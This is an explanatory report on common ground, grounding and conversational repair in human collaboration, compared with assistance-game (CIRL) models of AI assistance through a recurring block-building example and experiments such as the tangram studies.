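# Common ground and grounding in formal models of AI assistance

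## What are common ground and assistance games, and why compare them?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share, each aware that the other holds them too. Psychologists and philosophers of language use the idea to explain how people talk to each other and do things together. An assistance game is a mathematical model from artificial intelligence research in which a machine has to help a person but does not know at the start what the person wants. Both ideas concern two parties who cooperate while one knows more than the other, but they describe that situation in very different terms.

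### The block house

Two people sit at a table, using toy blocks to build a small house with four walls, a door and a red roof. Only one of them, the director, has seen the plan. The other, the builder, does most of the assembling. The director can talk, point, and put down a block now and then.

The builder has to learn the goal, which is what the house should look like, including how high the walls go and which side the door is on. The builder also has to work out what the director means along the way. "Put the long one across" only helps a builder who can tell which of several longish blocks is "the long one" and what it should go across. When the director points at a corner, it might mean "put it here" or "that one is wrong".

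The director's problem is easier to overlook, because the director already knows the plan. After saying "put the long one across", the director needs to know whether the builder has understood. A nod may mean yes, or it may be politeness. The director can see at once if the builder picks up the wrong block, but may not discover that the builder has the wrong idea about the door until three rows of wall are standing where it should be.

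### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

Common ground requires more than both partners having the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them.

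The difference also affects what the director says at the table. Suppose the builder glimpses the plan on the way in and sees that the roof is red, but the director does not notice the builder looking. Both now know the colour, but the director will still explain it because, as far as the director can tell, the builder does not know it.

Now suppose the director did notice the builder's glimpse, in a mirror, and the builder doesn't realise this. The director knows that the builder knows the roof should be red, so the director says "now the roof" and leaves the colour out. The builder, who thinks the glimpse went unseen, can't tell why. The director may have given up on red, in which case any colour will do.

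In a further version of the example, the builder saw the director watching in the mirror, but the director didn't notice. The builder now knows that the director knows that the builder knows the colour, and so interprets "now the roof" correctly. But the director can't count on this, because as far as the director can tell, the builder still thinks the glimpse was a secret. A careful director would therefore still state the colour. The guessing ends when the director says, "You saw the plan, so you know the roof is red."

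Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, built a series of cases like this about Ann, Bob and the film showing at the Roxy cinema. Each new condition ("Ann knows that Bob knows", and so on) seems sufficient until a further change to the story leaves Ann unsure again which film Bob will think she means.

Logicians and game theorists deal with the problem by taking the whole series at once. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, each perhaps thinking that nobody else knows. One of them says it aloud, and it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. (The vocabulary is a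 trap here. That entry uses "mutual knowledge" for what the students had before anyone spoke, while psychologists often use "mutual" for what they had afterwards.)

Common ground is looser than common knowledge in one respect, because it also includes beliefs and assumptions, which can be false. Whether it also needs the endless series is disputed. The psychologist Herbert Clark thinks no real mind could work that way. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) calculates that checking only the first four levels would take 30 separate statements for two people and more than 11,000 for nine tourists and their guide.

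The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way out in 1969. He suggested that people rely on a shared basis, which is an event or circumstance that each of them has information about. It indicates to each person that the other has this information too, and it also indicates the fact in question. The director's remark about the roof is a shared basis, and so is a plan lying face up between the two of them. Lewis's version has the advantage of being finite, and we can apply it in practice by looking for something that happened in the open.

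### Grounding, repair and joint action

Grounding is the process that adds to common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as the collective process by which people try to reach the shared belief that they have understood what one of them meant, well enough for current purposes. They call this standard of understanding the grounding criterion, and it depends on the task. "A bit to the left" needs little checking when the builder can shift the block again in a second, but the position of the door needs more. In one of their examples, an expert talking a novice through the assembly of a pump describes a spout as "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", waits for an "okay", and only then explains where to put it.

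In repair, one partner signals a problem of hearing, understanding or agreement, and the partners fix it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 languages from 8 families and found the same basic system in all of them. The person who receives an unclear message flags the problem, and the sender fixes it.

Joint action is the wider category, covering any activity that two or more people carry out by coordinating their actions, such as talking or moving a sofa together. Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026), in *Representing relations between individual contributions*, point out that people must coordinate at several levels, from single movements up to plans and intentions. Even building a three-block LEGO model, an example in *Language‐Invariant Strategies of Navigating Transitions in Joint Activities*, involves finding,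 placing and adjusting each block, and two people who build it together must agree on when one step ends and the next begins.

"Grounding" has another, more common meaning in AI. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in language technology use the word for almost any link between text and data or images. A robot that connects "red block" with the right patch of its camera image has grounded the phrase in that sense, but it has not yet grounded anything with the director, who still does not know whether it picked out the right block. The two processes can help each other. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), someone points at a flower during a conversation and says that it is a dahlia, which gives the listener a new word and something visible to attach it to. In this report, "grounding"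 always means the process between partners.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the now-standard form of the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the model is also known by that title, usually shortened to CIRL. They were concerned that people are bad at stating objectives, so a powerful machine with a fixed objective may well have the wrong one. In their game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a single reward function. The reward depends on a goal parameter, θ, that only the human can see.

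In the block house, θ is the plan. Every correct block earns both players the same points, and the builder has no other interests. A robot can share a human's reward without copying the human's desires. If it sees someone stumble towards the kitchen in the morning, it should conclude that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

The assistant cannot see θ, so it has to learn about it during the game, by watching what the human does and by acting and observing the results. The human gets no separate reward for teaching, but has a reason to help because a better-informed assistant increases the reward they both receive. A director who knows that the builder is watching may therefore place a block where it reveals the most about the plan, even if another move would have advanced the house faster.

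The block house example is close to a real experiment. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. The human sees the target house, but the assistant does not. A correct step adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible targets, too many for the assistant to try one by one. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too high. The human broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest of the excess. This looks much like repair, although the designers did not build repair into the model.

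A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in each situation. For example, the builder's policy might include "If the director points at a block, pick it up." The designers of an assistant also need at least a guess at the human's policy, called the human model, because without one the assistant cannot draw any conclusion from what the human does.

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Say the builder thinks a one-storey and a two-storey house equally likely. The director starts the bottom row with thick blocks. According to the human model, a director with a two-storey plan does this 80% of the time and a director with a one-storey plan 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the two-storey house a probability of

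(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

With a different human model the same blocks would have led to a different belief.

The last term is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem for a single agent who can see only part of the situation and must choose actions both for their direct results and for what they reveal. The builder, for example, sees the blocks on the table but not the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that once the designers fix a human model, finding the best policy for the assistant amounts to solving a POMDP. The director is then part of the builder's surroundings, a source of clues that behaves according to a known rule. This is mathematically convenient, but strange to anyone who comes from the study of conversation.

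### Why compare them, and what exactly to ask

One practical reason for the comparison is that assistance games are a proposal for how to build assistants, and people who work with current assistants complain of problems that grounding normally takes care of. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work with language models. In many of the exchanges these practitioners described, the person had to work out what had gone wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the system back to the task. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the same uneven division of effort in its review of earlier research.

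Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as a remedy for part of this. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, which pushes a model towards responses that human raters prefer. They argue that raters can be fooled, and that a system trained to give one highly rated answer has little incentive to ask what the user meant. An assistance game provides that incentive because the system's score depends on what the user really wants.

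An assistant can, however, ask clarifying questions without establishing common ground. Assistants now ask such questions more often, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how they affect the people who answer them. The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. Those who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time checking, and more often accepted a recommendation unchanged, including the faulty ones. They missed errors close to the topic of a question more often than other errors. The assistant had respected every preference they gave, so the questions worked as a way of collecting information, but they misled people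 about whether the assistant had understood the whole request.

The comparison also matters for theory because common interests don't guarantee mutual understanding. The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a human and a successfully aligned machine have purely common interests, and that alignment research accordingly gives less priority to credible communication, trust and commitment. The director and the builder also have purely common interests, but they can still end up with a wall where the door should be if either is wrong about what the other has understood.

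An assistance game is a model of two cooperating agents, so one can ask what it contains without settling what goes on inside a machine. This weakens the objection that common ground is a notion about human minds and doesn't belong in a theory of machines. Clark notes that a chatbot has no biography and belongs to no profession or town, which limits the common ground people can build with it, and he thinks they treat it as a real partner only under a kind of pretence. His warning is fair for today's chatbots, but it counts for less against comparing common ground with assistance games.

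So, do assistance games leave out common ground and grounding? The question has three readings.

One way to compare the two is to check whether the model has any quantity that represents what the players hold in common, or the director's confidence that the builder has understood. The builder's belief is about the plan, so it represents neither. But as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, both players know the starting probabilities, and for any given human policy either of them can work out what the assistant believes. On that account, the director (the human) never has to wonder what the builder (the assistant) has understood. One could say either that the model leaves out common ground or that it assumes it from the start.

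The comparison can also be about the behavior the model produces. The rules of chess do not mention forks, but good players use them. Similarly, optimal players of an assistance game teach and ask questions though no rule tells them to, and they may also do some kinds of checking and confirming. A nod is harder to explain this way because it adds nothing to the house. An optimal builder would use a move to nod only if it changed what the director did next, and it is hard to see how it could if the director can already calculate what the builder believes.

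It can also be about whether the model could be extended, for instance by making the director unsure of what the builder has understood. Some formal models of cooperation do include common ground. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), each partner reasons from the standpoint of an imagined "we" that considers only publicly shared information. It is unclear whether an assistance game could include something similar and remain solvable, since Lazarski and Fisac describe even the ordinary version as intractable in general.

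The answers may well differ. A model can produce some grounding without having a term for it, and a gap in the standard version may be easy or very hard to fill. A gap also isn't necessarily an oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and that a real system would have to cope with coordination problems. At the table, perfect coordination would mean that the director and the builder had agreed on what every tap, glance and pause would mean before the director saw the plan.

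## How do people check that they have understood each other, and what do they do when they have not?

Real partners make no such agreement in advance, so they check their understanding as they go. Most checks are too quick for anyone to remark on. One person says "yeah" while the other is still talking, moves a hand towards the right block, or gives an answer that fits the question.

### How an utterance becomes a contribution

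People look for positive signs that the other person has understood them, because a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. Many theories of conversation leave this out. Some assume that whatever a speaker says joins the common ground immediately, and others that it joins unless the listener objects. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, thought both assumptions too optimistic. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. If he notices nothing odd, he won't object, and he and Ann will have different ideas of what they have established.

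Clark and Schaefer call the resulting unit of conversation a contribution and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, A produces an utterance for B to consider, assuming that evidence of a certain strength from B will show that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence of understanding, assuming that A will take it that way. The contribution is complete when A and B reach the grounding criterion. On this account, asking a question takes two people, because uttering it is only the presentation phase.

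One of their examples comes from a collection of casual British conversations that researchers recorded secretly in and around universities. A man wants to know how much time off someone called Norman gets. He starts with "is it", breaks off, and begins again with "how much does Norman get off". This is the presentation, and it already contains a repair, because he has dropped his first wording and the listener has to work out which words still count.

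One man asks a question, and the other says "pardon". This reply opens the acceptance phase with evidence of trouble, since it shows that he noticed somebody speaking but didn't catch the words. The questioner repeats the whole question because "pardon" doesn't indicate which part the other man missed.

The listener then says "oh" to show that he now understands, or thinks he does. The questioner can't be sure yet, because people also say "oh" to things they have misheard. The answer, "only Friday and Monday", is better evidence because it names days, which fits a question about time off. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding. The questioner says "m" and lets the other man go on. Only now, after four turns, can the two of them agree that the six-word question was understood.

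### What counts as evidence

Clark and Schaefer list five main ways for B to show understanding, roughly from the weakest to the strongest. Here they are with examples from the block house:

| Evidence | What the builder might do after "put the long one across" |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keep watching the director without looking puzzled |
| Starting the relevant next contribution | Ask which block comes next |
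| Acknowledgement | Nod, or say "uh huh" |
| Demonstration | Say "so it goes over the door" |
| Display | Repeat "the long one, across" |

How much evidence of understanding a speaker wants depends on the material. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, according to Clark and Brennan. Someone dictating an address over the telephone will often split it into parts and wait for a "yes" after each. In ordinary talk, brief acknowledgements are enough, but listeners give them often. During long turns in the British recordings, the listener typically gave one after nine words.

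Traum questions the order of the list in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*. He argues that demonstration should usually rank above display, because a word-for-word repetition shows only that B heard the words, whereas a paraphrase also shows some grasp of what they mean. He also worries that going on to the next contribution may not show acceptance. A builder who asks which block comes next may have accepted the last instruction or may never have noticed it.

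Traum is right about the ranking, at least for instructions. "Put the long one across" is easy to hear but hard to interpret, so a director who hears it repeated learns very little about whether it was understood. Repetition is more useful for a telephone number, because the most likely error is a misheard digit, which the director would notice.

In Clark and Schaefer's account, B may have noticed nothing, noticed that A said something, heard the words correctly, or understood what A meant by them. Clark's later work adds one more step, which gives four levels: attending to A, identifying the words, understanding what A means, and taking up what A proposes.

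Each level normally depends on the ones below it. If the builder lays the long block over the door when asked, the builder has taken up the proposal, and could hardly have done so without understanding it, which required identifying the words, which required attention. One well-chosen action therefore gives evidence about all four levels, which is why people who are busy with a job rarely say "I heard you". Success at a lower level does not give the same evidence about the levels above it, because a builder can pay attention without understanding, or understand and still refuse.

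Even the downward inference can fail. Clark and Schaefer note that listeners sometimes understand what a speaker means without knowing exactly what they said. At the table, a builder might also put the right block in the right place by luck, or because it was the obvious next step anyway.

### Why the checking comes to an end

A also has to hear and understand B's "uh huh". If every acceptance needed its own acceptance, the process would never end. Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance calls for weaker evidence than the one before. In one recording, A gives a library book's number as "F six two". B repeats it, A says "yes", and B says "thanks very much". The evidence weakens from a full repetition to an acknowledgement to moving on, where the sequence ends. Clark and Brennan add that the weakest kinds of evidence, such as continued attention, are not separate presentations and so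 leave nothing further to accept.

Traum finds this unsatisfying, because the evidence needed must eventually shrink to nothing, and it is hard to tell "hardly any needed" from "none needed". He also cites a proof by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief if messages may be lost. Whoever sent the latest message can't be certain that it arrived, and if the receiver acknowledges it, the receiver can't be certain that the acknowledgement arrived.

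Clark and Marshall avoid this endless series of "I know that you know" with a version of Lewis's shared basis, which they call co-presence. The speaker, the listener and the thing in question are openly present together, as when the director and the builder can each see the other looking at a red block on the table. Each can then treat the block as common ground without relying on messages that could get lost, as long as each assumes that the other is paying attention at the same moment and can draw the same obvious conclusion.

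Clark and Marshall extended the idea beyond things in plain view. What one partner has just mentioned to the other is present in the conversation, much as the block is present on the table. Common ground can also come from belonging to the same community. Two bricklayers who know each other's trade can both assume that "lintel" needs no explanation.

Co-presence gives people good grounds to assume that something is common ground, but the assumption can be wrong, since the builder may be looking at the red block without paying attention to it. Co-presence is also weaker evidence that people have understood words than that they have noticed blocks. Traum complains that most AI researchers who worked on dialogue took co-presence to mean that information enters the common ground automatically, which is the assumption that Clark and Schaefer had set out to replace. But people at a table need only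 enough confidence to place the next block, not the guarantee that Halpern and Moses ruled out, because if they are wrong they can usually move it.

### Sharing the effort, and what the medium does to it

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that conversation partners try to minimize the work they do together, from the first words to the final acceptance. This replaced older theories, which held that a good speaker finds the shortest description that lets the listener pick out the right thing.

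On this principle, a speaker can save both people effort by starting with an imperfect expression. A speaker in a hurry says "what's-his-name" and supplies the name a moment later, or lets the listener supply it. A speaker who doesn't know what the listener will recognize tries out a description with a rising tone and waits. At the block table, it is less trouble for both people if the director says "the long one?" and the builder holds one up than if the director works out a flawless description of one block among thirty.

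The easiest way to check understanding depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have: the partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages without delay, can both send at once, keep their turns in order, can look back at earlier messages, and can revise a message before sending it. Face-to-face conversation has the first six, while letters and email have only the last two.

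When a medium lacks a feature, some techniques for checking understanding take more effort, while others are unaffected. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs, including those of formulating an utterance, waiting, changing speakers, pointing at things, and making and repairing mistakes. A spoken "okay" can overlap with the other person's words without interrupting them, but typing it on a shared keyboard link is disruptive. A long pause before an answer is significant in face-to-face conversation but not in a letter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a study by Philip Cohen in which people explained how to assemble a water pump. Those who spoke by telephone were more likely than those who typed to ask their partner to identify a part before they went on. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users of that discussion site often start to repair a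 misunderstanding, but nobody completes the repair.

The principle is easier to illustrate than to test. Effort has no single unit, and eleven costs that trade off against each other can explain almost any behaviour after the event. The principle makes firmer predictions when two people repeat the same task many times, because their joint effort should then fall in particular ways.

### The tangram experiments

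Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs set up such a task. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards. Every card showed a tangram, a black figure made of seven simple shapes that may look vaguely like a person or an animal but has no agreed name. The director's cards lay in a target order, and the builder, who here arranged cards instead of blocks, had to put the other set into that order. The two could say as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did six rounds in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each round. Only 2% of the cards ended up in the wrong place.

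One director introduced a figure as someone ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone, and from the fourth round on, "the ice skater". Other pairs called the same figure a ballerina, and that worked just as well.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
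| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed with one simple exchange, such as a description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the builder asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the builder added a detail and asked the director to confirm it | 37% | 2% |
| Figures that the partners checked again after an acceptance | 35% | 5% |

The lower rows matter more than the word counts because they show what the partners used the words for. Early on, the partners spent a large part of their talk asking, confirming and checking again. They no longer needed to do this once they had agreed on how to see a figure.

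A simpler explanation for the shorter descriptions is that each remaining card takes less describing as the cards on the table run out. This did happen, and in the first round descriptions became 4.6 words shorter with each position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that if this were the only cause, the decline should have been as steep in the last round, where it was only 0.4 words. That argument is weaker than it looks, because directors who use eight words for a figure have little left to cut. Earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer better answers the idea that directors simply improve with practice. They found that people shorten their descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder, so it matters whether somebody answers.

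Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, then asked what happens when the director gets a new partner. They ran 32 groups of three. In each group, the director did six rounds with one builder and six more with another, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. By the end of those rounds the original pairs were finishing in about 50 seconds, whichever condition they were in. The first round with the new builder took:

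- 70 seconds if the newcomer had sat silently beside the director;
- 128 seconds if the newcomer had watched the cards and heard the conversation on a monitor next door, as the director knew;
- 196 seconds if the newcomer had been elsewhere, doing something unrelated;
- 217 seconds if the newcomer had sat in the room and heard everything without seeing the cards.

The last two times are too close to tell apart statistically, so hearing "the ice skater" repeatedly did not detectably help someone who had never seen which figure it went with. The gap between 70 and 128 seconds arose even though both newcomers had seen the same cards and heard the same words. But the one at the table could exchange glances with the director, and each could tell what the other was attending to. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that taking part in a conversation, even silently, gives people firmer grounds for common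 ground than receiving the same information from outside. People may also have paid less attention to a monitor and so learned less from it, and the timings can't separate the two explanations.

### Names that belong to a pair

People stick to conventions like "the ice skater" even when they no longer need them. *The positive side of a negative reference* recounts Susan Brennan and Clark's finding that speakers who had called something "the old couch" tended to keep doing so even when it was the only couch in question and "the couch" would have been enough. Brennan and Clark explain this by a conceptual pact, a tacit agreement between two particular people to think of a thing in a certain way. Keeping to the pact sometimes means using an extra word, but it saves the listener from wondering whether a new name means a new object.

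If these really are agreements, they should hold only between the people who made them, and there is good evidence that they do. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* reviews studies in which directors were less likely to keep using an established name with a new partner, and builders were less likely to expect a new partner to use it. Children do the same with each other by the age of four.

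Researchers disagree about why speakers use different words with different partners. Speakers may be reasoning about what each partner knows, or seeing a partner may simply remind them of the words they used together. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* discusses an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers described tangrams to one partner for four rounds, to another for four more, and then to the first again. They began to hedge when the new partner arrived. Back with the first partner, they returned smoothly to the old names, although they had used other names more recently. This is hard to explain if people just repeat whatever they said last, but it fits a subtler memory account in which the figure and the partner together act as the cue.

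The two accounts lead to different predictions when the partner is the same person but the shared knowledge has changed, for instance because the builder was out of the room when the director renamed a block. A director who relies on memory alone would use the new name.

### Repair

Problems are common in conversation, and speakers catch many of them themselves. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, distinguished who signals a problem from who fixes it. In self-initiated repair, the speaker signals the problem, as when a director says that a figure's legs point "to the left-er, I mean, to the right". In other-initiated repair, the listener signals it and the speaker usually fixes it.

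Self-repair is much more common than repair by the listener. The three sociologists use "preference" to mean that conversation gives the speaker the earliest opportunity to make a repair, not that speakers want to correct themselves. The speaker has the first chance to start a repair, within the turn that causes the trouble. The listener has the next chance, and the speaker has the one after that. In a manuscript from the early 1970s, Sacks and Schegloff report that the number of repairs falls with each later chance.

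*On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* sets out five formats from the 1977 paper that a listener can use to ask for a repair. At the block table, the listener might say "huh?", "which?", "the long what?", "the long one?" or "you mean the red one?". The later formats show more of what the listener has understood.

Dingemanse and colleagues sort listeners' requests for repair into three types in a comparison of languages that included Argentine Sign Language. In an open request ("huh?"), the listener signals only that something went wrong. In a restricted request ("who?"), the listener identifies the part that needs attention. In a restricted offer ("you mean John?"), the listener proposes an answer for the speaker to confirm. They found 2,053 repairs started by listeners in 48.5 hours of informal conversation among family and friends, about one every 1.4 minutes.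 The three types made up 92% of these repairs.

The same conditions governed the choice in every language studied. People mostly make an open request, such as "huh?", when they caught too little to ask a more specific question. An estimated 39% of requests are open when nothing in particular interferes. That figure rises to between 76% and 78% if there was noise, if two people talked at once, or if the listener was busy with something else, and it falls to 9% if the unclear turn was an answer to a question.

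The type of request also affects how much work each person does. A speaker who hears "huh?" has to repeat everything, but one who hears "you mean the red one?" need only say "yes", because the listener has done most of the work. On average, the request and the fix together were about as long as the turn that caused the trouble. Dingemanse and colleagues see precise questions as altruistic, since "huh?" would always be easiest for the listener to say. But a listener who says "huh?" may get the same unclear words back, so asking a precise question can also be selfish. Either motive fits the principle of least collaborative effort. The rates come from relaxed talk at home, and people assembling something may well have different ones.

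All of this assumes that the listener notices the problem. Often the listener is sure they have understood, and the misunderstanding shows only in what they do next. *Repair After Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes a case from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which ones are open. "Most of 'em", he says, and starts pointing. She tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He has no reason to ask what "ones" means because he thinks he knows, and she has no reason to explain until she hears his answer.

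Schegloff calls this third position repair because the misunderstood turn comes first, the response that reveals the misunderstanding second, and the repair third. The speaker often says "no", rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters") and then gives the right one ("I mean the roads"). One more regular opportunity comes in fourth position, when the listener notices the mistake and responds afresh. Later repairs do occur, but Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* treats the one it analyses as rare. At the block table, a delayed repair causes a problem that it doesn't cause in conversation, because the builder keeps building in the meantime.

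People also sometimes pretend to understand, trusting that they will work out the meaning later. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that rejecting a description is embarrassing, because it implies either that the speaker chose it badly or that the listener is slow. Partners may also differ in how much understanding they consider enough. In an example from Clark and Brennan, a father explains a game to his five-year-old son, who is satisfied long before the father is. A nod is therefore evidence that the listener is willing to claim understanding, which they may not fully have.

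### Do people really keep track of common ground?

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues doubted that people pay such careful attention to what their partners know. In their best-known experiment, the director and the builder sat on opposite sides of a set of pigeonholes, some of which had a back panel that blocked the director's view. The director asked for "the small candle". The builder could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director, so the director had to mean the second smallest. Builders often looked first at the hidden candle, and some reached for it, although they knew that the director couldn't see it. Keysar concluded that people first interpret what they hear from their own point of view, then use common ground to correct mistakes.

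This finding is important, and later work on timing supports part of it. *The positive side of a negative reference* reports a delay between processing the words and using common ground, and *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* also divides the process into two stages. These results make it hard to argue that listeners consult common ground before they do anything else.

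The contribution model doesn't depend on people taking each other's perspective from the start. It describes what two people establish over several turns, while Keysar measured what one of them does in the first moments of hearing a phrase. When a listener reaches for the wrong candle, the director can see the misunderstanding and say "no, the other one". The pigeonhole task is also unusually hard, because the hidden candle fits the words better than the right one does. And if people do start from their own point of view, they need grounding more, since partners who always took each other's perspective correctly would have little to check.

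Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people in conversation automatically copy each other's words and sentence patterns, because hearing a word makes it easier to produce. They also proposed that using the same words brings people's understanding of the situation closer. On this view, partners come to understand each other largely without keeping track of what the other knows, and they need to keep track only when the automatic process fails.

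Alignment of this kind could easily produce "the ice skater", but it has more trouble explaining what happened when partners changed. By the end of the sixth round, all the directors in that experiment had had the same practice and had short names ready. If copying were the whole explanation, they should have kept using those names with anybody. Instead, they used 15 words per figure with a newcomer who had sat beside them and 30 with one who had been elsewhere. Some of the extra words must have been answers to the newcomer's questions, so the director's foresight can't explain the whole difference, but questions and answers are still grounding rather than copying. Mills and Redeker (2023), in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, likewise found that partners coordinate their descriptions better when their dialogue includes self-repair. The most plausible view is that copying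 achieves a lot with little effort and that grounding deals with what copying can't guarantee.

The last objection is that the theory is too mentalistic, because it defines success as a mutual belief about understanding, which nobody can observe. Schegloff describes shared understanding without appealing to such beliefs. When someone answers "How are you?" with "Fine", the answer shows that they took the first turn to be finished, to be a question, and to call for a short reply. By answering, agreeing or refusing, each speaker also shows how they understood the previous turn, and anyone can see whether they understood it correctly. On this account, people secure understanding through the way they take turns, and what goes on in their heads matters much less.

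The two descriptions are equivalent for most of the exchanges in this section, with Schegloff using "display" for what Clark and Schaefer call "evidence". They differ when a speaker's choice depends on something the preceding talk does not reveal. For example, the director's choice to mention the colour of the roof depended on having noticed the builder glimpse the plan. The conversation up to that point is the same whether or not the director noticed, so the explanation has to lie in what the director believes about the builder. The grounding criterion raises a similar difficulty for a purely behavioural account, because the same nod will satisfy a director who is placing a loose block but not one who is about to glue it.

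The objection succeeds against an endless series of beliefs, which Clark also rejects, but it does not rule out all beliefs about a partner's understanding. The director needs only an estimate of how well the builder has understood, a standard for that estimate that is higher when more is at stake, and ways to improve the estimate when it falls short. Traum has already turned a simplified version of the contribution model into one that a dialogue program can update after every utterance.

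## How do collaborators come to have the same goal?

Partners can understand everything the other says and still want to build different things, so they also need a way to reach a shared goal. How much they need to talk to do this depends on who has the goal at the start.

### Three cases

One partner may already have the goal, as the director has the plan of the block house, and the other has to learn it from them.

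The director may work out the goal while explaining it to the builder. Suppose the director has no plan, only a wish for something like a cottage from a childhood holiday. The director asks for a door in the middle, sees it there, and realizes it belongs on the left. Better questions from the builder would help only up to a point, because some of them have no answer yet.

Collaborators may also settle on a goal together. For example, two people might get a box of blocks and the instruction "build a house" when neither has a particular house in mind.

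A single job can involve more than one of these cases, because large goals contain smaller ones. A customer may know exactly which kitchen they want but still have to agree with the fitter on which wall to start with. An assistance game keeps its goal parameter fixed throughout, so it most directly describes the case where one partner hands a goal to the other. Poelitz and colleagues similarly distinguish AI requests that largely determine the answer from joint work in which the person and the system have to negotiate goals and scope.

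### Proposals and what becomes of them

In *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Clark analyses a video of two people, whom he calls Ann and Burton, assembling a wooden television stand from a kit in about 15 minutes. An experimenter gave them the main goal, but they had to settle almost everything else between them. In one 20-second stretch, they attached a crosspiece to a side through paired actions, such as Burton holding the side steady while Ann fixed the crosspiece to it. As they worked, they discussed which piece to use, whether the pegs would stay in, and who should do what.

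Throughout this talk, Clark finds exchanges in which one partner proposes something for the two of them to do or take to be true, and the other responds. Burton picks up the top piece and says, "Now let's do this one." Ann says "Okay", and they have a joint project. Either part of the exchange can be a gesture. When Ann holds out a screw and asks if Burton wants to put the screws in, he reaches for it. In the previous section, "acceptance" meant that a listener had understood, but Ann's "Okay" also means that she agrees.

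Ann could have done something else. Clark distinguishes four responses to a proposal:

- The partner accepts it, as Ann did.
- The partner alters it. Burton asks whether a peg is big enough, and instead of yes or no Ann says she guesses so, because there is no other side for it to come out of. Burton goes along with that.
- The partner rejects it, perhaps with a reason.
- The partner disregards it. Ann asks "They snap in?" as she snaps the rollers in, and Burton carries on without a word.

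Alteration is the most interesting of the four for the origin of goals, because the two collaborators end up with a position that neither held at the start. A proposal commits only the person who makes it. In an example from Clark's *Joint commitment* (2012), someone asks a stranger the way to City Hall, but the stranger may not know it.

When the partner does agree, each person commits to a part in the activity on condition that the other does too. Clark calls the sum of these conditional commitments a joint commitment. It has to cover who takes part, in which roles, what they will do, when and where, but partners say little of this aloud. Burton made it obvious that he would attach the top piece by picking it up. After Ann put in one peg, both assumed that she would put in the next. In several other pairs, both partners assumed that the man was in charge, apparently because they thought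 of building furniture as a man's job. Clark counts this as one way of reaching agreement, though it gives neither partner a chance to reject the arrangement.

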